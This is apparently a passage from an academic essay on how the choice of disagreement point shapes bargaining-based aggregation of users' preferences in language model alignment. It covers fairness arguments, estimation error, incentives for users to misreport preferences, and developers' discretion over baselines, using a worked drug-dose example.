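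In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry argues against combining self-interest with a moral limit on the starting point. If people cooperate only because they benefit, those who can harm others have no reason to give up that advantage. If they would give it up because it is unfair, Barry sees no reason for them to let the remaining differences in bargaining power decide the outcome. He concludes that justice depends on what everyone could reasonably accept from an impartial point of view, not on what each gains over having no agreement.

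The second half of Barry's dilemma isn't fully convincing. Impartial people might still want a baseline, because they need a way to combine preferences that have no common scale. They would choose it because it was fair and practical, and it wouldn't have to match what would happen if they fought.

Gauthier and Barry disagree about what would make self-interested people keep an agreement. That question matters less for a language model than it does in politics, because the developer runs the policy whether or not users cooperate. The usual practical reason for respecting threats is that powerful parties will otherwise walk away. That applies to the company and perhaps to its largest customers, but hardly at all to an individual user. This leaves the designer with the question of what is fair, and there Rawls's case against rewarding threats is hard to answer.

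### What users could threaten

An individual user who leaves puts pressure on the company but not on other users. Leaving passes Gauthier's test almost by definition, because the others end up where they would be if that user were absent. A designer could reasonably count a better product elsewhere as an outside option.

Groups have more power than individuals. If a group that pays for most of the service leaves, everyone who stays could get a worse model. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's axioms to bargaining in which every coalition has its own set of threats. In one version, they require each coalition's threats to be solutions to a smaller bargaining problem of the same kind, so what a group can threaten depends on what its subgroups can threaten.

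A group can also have a good complaint without threatening anyone. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players would each get 3 points if they acted separately. The Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating without the third. Two groups of users who would be better served by sharing a model of their own could make the same complaint, and a baseline that includes only what each user would have alone doesn't account for it.

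Withholding feedback is a weak threat. If a user stops rating responses, the developer estimates that user's preferences less accurately, which mostly affects that user and others with similar tastes. The threat would be stronger if the raters supplied something everyone needed, such as pharmacists' corrections to answers about drug doses.

Public pressure is the most likely of the three to hurt users on the other side. A campaign against full answers could lead a nervous company to make its model refuse all medical questions, which might leave even some of the campaigners worse off.

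In a hypothetical bargain, these threats affect the outcome only if the designer includes them in the disagreement point. Most users can't carry out a serious threat, so a simulation that included one would give them power they don't have. Where threats are real, including them would favor groups that are rich, well organized or willing to do damage, and would give other groups a reason to become more like them. The designer would also have to guess how much harm each group could do and whether it would follow through.

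A company may still need to respond to pressure, because a policy that provokes a boycott or a new law may not last. It can respond by ruling out policies it can't sustain and explaining why. The company would mislead people if it lowered someone's disagreement value to reflect the pressure and then presented the result as a fair bargain.

Protests can also contain information. If pharmacists complain that full answers are hurting patients, the designer may have misestimated some users' rewards or left out people the answers affect. The designer should then correct V_i or add the missing people to the bargain. Also treating the complaint as a threat would give the pharmacists extra influence for being able to cause trouble, beyond what they deserve for being right.

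### What each baseline takes for granted

Excluding threats doesn't settle which baseline to use. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one takes as the default. Suppose user 2 will accept a new model only in return for some concession. If user 2 is entitled to the old model, this is an ordinary trade. If everyone is entitled to the new one, it looks more like extortion. The table lists what each of the four candidate baselines assumes.

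| Baseline | What users are entitled to | What happens without agreement | Who gains | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | What the model gave them before this round of training | The developer keeps the earlier model | Users whose tastes match the earlier training data | Users whose tastes that data left out |
| Uniform or random policy | An average over the listed responses, or an equal chance of control | The model picks a response at random, or a randomly chosen user decides | Users whose favorite has many versions on the list, or users with unusual tastes | Anyone who disputes the list, or thinks some wishes deserve no weight |
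| Worst outcome | Nothing better than the worst the model could give them | Each user gets their own worst outcome, even if no single policy would produce this | Users whose worst outcome is mild | Users with the most to lose |
| Status quo | What they have today | The current arrangement continues | Users whom the current arrangement suits | Newcomers, and users whom it serves badly |

The reference policy gives users a claim to the results of earlier training in which they had no say. A uniform policy gives them a claim to an average that depends on who listed the options. Random dictatorship has a clearer moral basis, since it gives everyone an equal chance of control, but that includes people whose wishes others find repugnant. The status quo protects existing holdings, as Buchanan recommended, and so it also protects whatever people gained by pressuring the company in the past.

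The worst-outcome baseline has nearly the same effect as a threat, even though it seems to assume the least. User 1, who hates garbled text, is in the same position as Luke, who hates noise. Both get less because a breakdown would hurt them more. Nobody is threatening user 1, but the Nash solution is the same as if somebody could credibly threaten to make the model produce garbled text. Rawls's objection applies here, since being easy to hurt is no reason to receive less. The baseline is easier to defend if the worst outcome only helps measure how strongly users feel, which is how Dhillon and Mertens use it. A designer who uses it this way should say so, and not describe the worst outcome as what users would get without a deal.

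### Simulating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems work out what the people affected by a decision would agree to. Contractualism is the view that such agreements determine what is right. Since real negotiation takes a lot of time and resources, the system would approximate it with less demanding methods. It could simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply an existing rule. It would save the more demanding methods for unusual or important cases.

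In their formal version, an arrangement's value is the Nash product of everyone's gains "relative to a non-cooperative baseline". The system chooses the method whose expected product minus cost is highest. Subtracting the cost brings back the problem of scale. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product but not the cost, so the system might switch to a higher-cost method for no good reason.

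A non-cooperative baseline could range from people ignoring one another to open conflict. Levine and colleagues also describe a contract as leaving each person better off than their best outside option, without deception, manipulation or coercion. This description rules out threats but allows more than one baseline.

Their examples suggest a more definite baseline. In the first, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbors have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, so a system that understood the purpose of the ban could allow an exception. In another, an AI agent needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't reach. The agent is supposed to imagine whether someone protected by a rule would waive that protection because they would benefit from breaking the rule. That benefit is measured against a world in which everyone follows the rule, so these simulated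 bargains start from existing rights.

Under a noise ordinance like the one in the first example, Luke and Matthew's disagreement point would be silence, and Braithwaite's method would give Luke the larger share of the evenings. Starting from existing rights is sensible where law or custom has settled who is entitled to what. It helps less with a model's defaults, because no comparable rule determines whether users are entitled to full answers about drug doses.

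Levine and colleagues tested the approach on 240 cases that AI agents might face. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a bargain answered both halves almost perfectly but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules did badly on the half where breaking one would help everyone. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, so the experiment shows that models can reason this way when prompted, but not that the people in the cases would have agreed.

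### What people accept

When two people who care only about expected money divide a fixed sum, the Nash solution works as it did in the drug-dose example, so an extra dollar in one person's disagreement payoff should raise that person's share by 50 cents. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested this prediction experimentally in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), varying the disagreement payoffs from round to round. Shares moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than 50 cents on the dollar. This was true whether people made simultaneous demands or bargained freely, and with sums that differed by a factor of four. Concern for the other person's payoff could explain the weak response, but risk aversion couldn't.

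People therefore seem reluctant to use all their bargaining power. However, the experimenters assigned the disagreement payoffs. People might respond more strongly to payoffs that someone had earned, and they might resent payoffs secured by threatening harm.

Moore and colleagues had people judge compromises between groups instead of bargaining for themselves. People strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product of benefits when it differed from the one with the larger sum. The product and sum rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and about 17 percent of the time when benefits could take any value from 1 to 101.

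The result also depends on the baseline for measuring gains, which in their formula is a benefit of zero. Suppose that each medical visit in the earlier example would become 40 dollars more expensive if no proposal passed. The gains would then be 41, 141 and 141 dollars under the unequal proposal and 91 dollars each under the equal one, so the unequal proposal would have the larger product. Anyone who still chose the equal one would be rejecting the product rule measured from that baseline, perhaps out of concern for the group that gains least. The experiment therefore supports the product rule only in combination with a baseline of zero benefit.

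They also gave the scenarios to language models, including GPT-4, and found that the models' choices differed from people's in important ways. Those models are now old, but anyone who plans to simulate a bargain with a model should check whether the differences remain.

Even better evidence about what people accept wouldn't settle what they are entitled to. Luke might accept 17 evenings out of 43 because he finds the division fair, or because he expects Matthew to play the trumpet all night if he refuses. An observer who saw only the agreement couldn't tell which. Third parties have nothing to fear from Matthew, so their judgments avoid this problem, but their approval doesn't answer Luke's complaint if he thinks the division is unfair. Their judgments are still useful to a developer, who has to explain the model's defaults to its users. It would be even more useful to show people the same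 change in a model's behavior with different accounts of what would happen without it, and see whether their judgments of fairness change.

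## Which baselines can be estimated, and who can manipulate them

A baseline that people accept as fair is of little use if the developer can't measure it, or if someone can manipulate it to get a better result. The four candidates differ a lot in how easy they are to measure and to manipulate.

### Averages and minimums

The reference policy and the deployed model are the easiest baselines to measure. The developer samples responses, scores them with each user's reward model and takes the average. In the drug-dose example, the Nash result depends on d1 − d2, which has a standard deviation of about 8.9 points across individual responses from the reference policy. With 1,000 sampled responses, the share of full answers is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than half a percentage point.

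More sampling doesn't correct errors in the reward model. Latham and Moharrami, whose comparisons use responses from the reference policy, assume that rewards are a linear function of known features. Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is the product of two terms. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons, and the second is large when the policy's responses have features on which the compared responses rarely differed. They add that a reference policy can give every response some probability and still leave parts of the data too sparse to be useful. If it produced garbled text once in 10,000 responses, only about two in 10,000 comparisons would include any. One third of the estimated value of a uniform baseline over the three responses would then depend on those few comparisons.

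When rewards are linear, the error in estimating a user's gain over the reference policy depends only on how the new policy's average features differ from the reference's. A small change in behavior therefore brings a small error, and the gain from keeping the reference policy is exactly zero. With little data, a cautious method such as that of Zhong and colleagues, which judges each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the comparisons, would stay near a reference baseline. If gains are measured from a uniform baseline instead, even the gain from keeping the reference policy is uncertain. These bounds assume that the linear model is right. If it isn't, Latham and Moharrami warn that some error may remain however much data the developer collects.

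People who stopped using a deployed model because they disliked it no longer rate its responses, so an average over the remaining users makes the status quo look better than it was. If the status quo means a rival product or no assistant at all, the reward model may have nothing to score, so the developer has to ask users what that alternative is worth to them.

The worst outcome is the hardest to measure because it is a minimum. Suppose 100 garbled texts are equally bad for a user, and the reward model scores each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. On average, the lowest score will be about 2.5 points too low, or about 3.2 points too low with 1,000 texts. The errors don't average out, because taking the minimum selects the text with the most negative error.

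If both users' scores were equally noisy, the two biases would cancel in d1 − d2. But suppose user 2 has answered fewer questions, so their scores have errors of 3 points instead of 1. With 100 garbled texts, the estimate of user 2's worst outcome is about 7.5 points too low and user 1's is about 2.5 points too low, which raises user 1's Nash value from 1 to 3.5. The worst-outcome baseline therefore tends to penalize the users the developer has the least data on.

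### When a user has little room to gain

When a user's largest possible gain is small, a small error in measuring it can greatly change the fractions that the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules use.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* gives a bound for its predictors. Let Δ be the smallest room for improvement that any group has over the baseline. Let ε be a bound on the error in any group's estimated loss. The solution computed from data then gives the worst-off group a fraction that falls short of the best achievable one by at most

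C · ε / Δ,

where C is a constant. The theorem requires ε to be below Δ/4, which ensures that each group's estimated room is at least half its true room. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving Δ means that the developer needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

The same arithmetic applies to policies. With each user's best value set at 10, Δ is 12 points under the worst-outcome baseline, 7.33 under the uniform policy, 4 under the reference policy and 2 under the status quo. Under the status quo, user 2 has only those 2 points left to gain. If the developer underestimates user 2's disagreement value by half a point, user 2's measured fraction at the existing policy rises from 0 to 20 percent. Under the worst-outcome baseline, the same error changes user 2's fraction at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 68.75 to 70 percent. If the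 baseline were the best policy for one user, Δ would be zero and that user's fraction would be undefined.

On this measure the worst-outcome baseline does best and the status quo worst, which reverses the earlier order. But ε varies by baseline, and it is likely to be much larger where the designer relies on scores for responses that people have rarely compared, so the extra room doesn't make the worst outcome a safe choice.

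The half-point error affects the chosen policy less than it affects the fractions. With the status quo baseline, it moves user 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky value by about 0.4 points. The Nash rule doesn't divide by anyone's room to gain, and the same error moves its result by 0.25 points under any of the four baselines, as long as the bargain stays feasible. The 1/Δ problem is most serious for a developer who wants to promise every user a certain percentage of their possible improvement.

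### What a false report is worth

An error in a user's scores has the same effect whether it comes from the reward model or from the user. Suppose user 1 values garbled text at −10 but reports −2, and user 2 answers honestly.

| Baseline | Weight on garbled text | User 1's Nash value if honest | After the false report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Uniform policy | 1/3 | 3.67 | 5 | 1.33 |
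| Reference policy | 0.1 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Status quo | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

There is a simple rule behind these numbers. If user 1 overstates the value of a response y by m points, and the baseline gives that response with probability π_0(y), the measured d_1 rises by m · π_0(y). User 1's Nash value rises by half as much, or

m · π_0(y) / 2.

The rule holds when each point one user gains along the frontier takes one point from the other, and no efficient policy uses the response in question. For the worst-outcome baseline, the weight is 1 as long as user 1 scores garbled text lowest. Once user 1 rates garbled text above a referral, the referral becomes the worst outcome and further exaggeration has no effect. User 1 can reach at most 6 this way.

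A user gains by making a bad outcome seem milder than it is and loses by exaggerating how bad it is, as people usually do when they complain. If both users claimed that garbled text was no worse than their second-choice response, the disagreement point would be (0, 0) and the model would answer in full half the time. These lies would remove garbled text from the bargain, as many critics of this baseline want, but an honest user would do worse than a dishonest one.

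Other rules can also be manipulated this way. With the worst-outcome baseline, the false score of −2 raises user 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky value from 3.75 to 5. The relative utilitarian rule is far more vulnerable, since a score of −1.9 is enough to switch the model from always referring to always answering in full, which raises user 1's value from 0 to 10.

User 1 could get the same results by exaggerating the gap between full answers and referrals, because a scale-free rule treats scores of 50, 0 and −10 the same as 10, 0 and −2. Neither lie works in this example when the status quo is the disagreement point, because that policy never produces garbled text and is already efficient.

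The status quo loses this protection when there is a compromise to bargain over. Suppose the model can again give a general dose range, which each user values at 7. With the status quo as the baseline, the Nash solution gives user 1 a value of 3.33 and user 2 a value of 8.57. If user 1 claims to value the compromise at 5, the model gives it more often, which raises user 1's true value to 3.73 and lowers user 2's to 8.4. With the reference policy as the baseline, the same lie raises user 1's value from 7.61 to 8.41. The choice of baseline can therefore limit the reward for lying about responses nobody wants, but not for lying about responses the model will give.

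Users who compare responses rather than score them can still lie about which one they prefer. Suppose a gap of 10 points means that a user picks the better response 95 percent of the time. An honest user 1 would pick garbled text over a referral in 5 percent of comparisons, while a user 1 who wanted a score of −2 would have to pick it in about 36 percent. A developer might notice this, since nobody sincerely likes garbled text. The lie would be much harder to notice if the worst response were tips for exceeding the safe dose, which some people do want.

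Asking users for their disagreement values would be worse, since every overstatement would then enter the calculation in full. Economists often treat sensitivity to these values as a virtue. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* makes it an axiom that a player's payoff must strictly increase with that player's disagreement payoff. Lahiri (1990), in *Threat Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information and Nash Solution*, asks when reporting these payoffs truthfully would be an equilibrium. In a real negotiation, players who claim too much risk a collapse of the talks. When a developer computes the bargain, users have less to fear from a collapse, because the developer will give them some model anyway.

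### The cost of making honesty pay

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies manipulation by labelers in a setting without a disagreement point. Each of k labelers receives a fixed set of comparisons and can answer as if they had different preferences to influence the final policy. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better than answering honestly, whatever the others do.

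They prove that two existing methods fail this test: the method of Zhong and colleagues, whose guarantees assume that feedback isn't strategic, and a method that maximizes the lowest value any labeler gets. Their example for the first method has two responses that differ on two features. Response a has 1/2 of each feature, while response b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. If both are honest, a has the higher total value, 1 against 3/4, and labeler 1 gets 1/2. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method picks b and labeler 1 gets 3/4.

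A single liar can also destroy almost all of the group's welfare. In another of their examples, all labelers but one want response a, and the remaining labeler gets a tiny benefit from b. Response b also has a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care about it as strongly as the method allows, this labeler gets b chosen. The example depends on the others' preferences being so weak that one labeler reporting the maximum outweighs all of them together. A rule that put every user's rewards on a 0–1 scale would block this attack, but it wouldn't stop user 1 from understating how bad garbled text is, since that lie works by changing the scale.

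Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method produces at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers. Their proof relies on a voting theorem that limits truthful lotteries to mixing two kinds of procedure: picking one voter's favorite, or choosing between two options fixed in advance. In their worst case, each labeler's favorite is worthless to everyone else, but all of them value one compromise almost as highly as their favorite. Picking one labeler's favorite therefore helps only that labeler, even though the compromise would help all k.

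Such compromises are the main reason to bargain. Random dictatorship gives users no reason to lie when it is the final decision, but they can gain by lying when it is only the baseline. With the general dose range available, honest bargaining from random dictatorship gives each user 7. If user 1 falsely claims to value the dose range at 4, user 1 gets 7.68 and user 2 gets 5.42.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the researchers offer a method that does better under extra assumptions. The method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, takes the median across labelers, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A labeler who already wants more of a feature than the median can't move the median by exaggerating. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler answers more comparisons. If the number of labelers also grows, the resulting policy approaches the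 best average welfare.

The method assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which often isn't true of language. Making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer. The method also needs data covering every policy a false report might produce, including bad ones, so it faces the same shortage of unusual responses as the uniform baseline. And it isn't a bargain, because if two users want full answers and a third wants referrals, the median weight favors full answers and the third user gets nothing.

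### The developer's choices

A developer can manipulate the result without reporting anything false. In the example, a developer who wants user 1 to get value v only needs a baseline where d1 − d2 = 2v − 10. The raw model and the tuned checkpoint described earlier lead to 36 and 71 percent full answers, respectively. If the model changed gradually between them, some intermediate checkpoint would lead to almost any share in that range. The developer could pick the one that gave the result it wanted and truthfully call it the reference policy.

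The other baselines leave as much discretion. Adding paraphrases to a list changed the result under the uniform baseline from 18 to 68 percent, and one extreme response changed the result under the worst-outcome baseline from 10 to 100 percent. If the baseline is the status quo, the developer can choose when the bargaining happens. A company that wanted 60 percent full answers could release a model that gave them, wait a month and then hold the bargain. That policy is already efficient, so the individual rationality requirement would keep it in place.

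The developer also knows more than any user about how these choices affect the outcome. *Maximin Relative Improvement* predicts that a field's conventions will settle the baseline in most applications, as they do when a statistician compares a prediction with the overall average. Developers of language models have no such convention yet.

If the developer had to announce an exact checkpoint, list or date as the baseline before collecting preferences, it couldn't try several baselines on the finished data and keep the most convenient. But a developer who could guess users' preferences from earlier products could still pick a convenient baseline in advance, and strategic users would learn from the announcement which responses to lie about. The developer could reduce the second problem by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint or list, then revealing the file after people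 have answered. Anyone could then check that the developer hadn't replaced it.

Once the developer has the reward models, reporting results under several baselines takes little extra work. In the drug-dose example, the share of full answers under the Nash rule ranges from 10 to 71 percent depending on the baseline. The dispute over baselines would hardly matter if the range were 45 to 50 percent. The developer still has to pick one baseline, but the report would show user 2 that using the reference policy instead of the status quo left them about 5 points worse off, which gives them something specific to contest.

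### Averaging over baselines

A designer who can't decide between baselines could treat the disagreement point as uncertain. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, examined problems of this kind, where the parties know which outcomes are possible but not what will happen if they fail to agree. They can wait until they find out, or settle now on the basis of the average disagreement point. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain an axiom from this literature called disagreement point concavity, which requires that nobody prefer to wait. For two equally likely disagreement points d and e, it says that every party's payoff must satisfy

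F(S, (d + e)/2) ≥ (F(S, d) + F(S, e))/2,

where F is the bargaining rule and S the feasible set.

With the three original responses, averaging the four disagreement points gives (−0.5, 2.62), and the Nash solution is 34 percent full answers. Averaging the four Nash results gives the same number, because the frontier is straight. The two procedures can give different results when a compromise is available. Suppose the model can give the general dose range, and the designer gives equal weight to the reference policy and the status quo. Averaging the two Nash results gives (5.47, 7.07), while bargaining from the average disagreement point gives (7, 7). The second procedure is more efficient, since user 1 gains 1.53 points and user 2 loses only 0.07. Because user 2 loses, however, the Nash rule violates the axiom here.

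The rule that gives everyone an equal gain always satisfies this axiom. If two outcomes each give equal gains, their average does too, and the average is feasible because S is convex. The rule can therefore give everyone at least that much. The Nash rule does satisfy other axioms of this type. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterizes a family of rules that includes both rules.

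Bossert and Peters consider more pessimistic parties, who judge an uncertain bargain by the smaller of their possible gains. An efficient rule for such parties must make everyone's gains move in the same direction when the disagreement point changes, so one party cannot gain more from one baseline while another gains more from the other. The equal-gain rule also has this property, but it needs a common reward scale.

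All of this work assumes that the parties would eventually learn the true disagreement point. Users of a language model won't, because they are uncertain about what is fair, and no later event will settle that. The argument that nobody should prefer to wait is therefore weak here. Averaging is still a reasonable hedge, and it doesn't require comparing one user's rewards with another's, since each user's four values are on that user's own scale. But someone has to choose the weights, and a developer could adjust them as easily as the baseline.

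Averaging also spreads the effects of false reports. With equal weights on all four baselines, user 1 gains 1.43 points by reporting a false score for garbled text. That is much less than under the worst-outcome baseline alone, but more than three times as much as under the reference policy. Leaving the worst outcome out of the average would cut the gain to 0.58.
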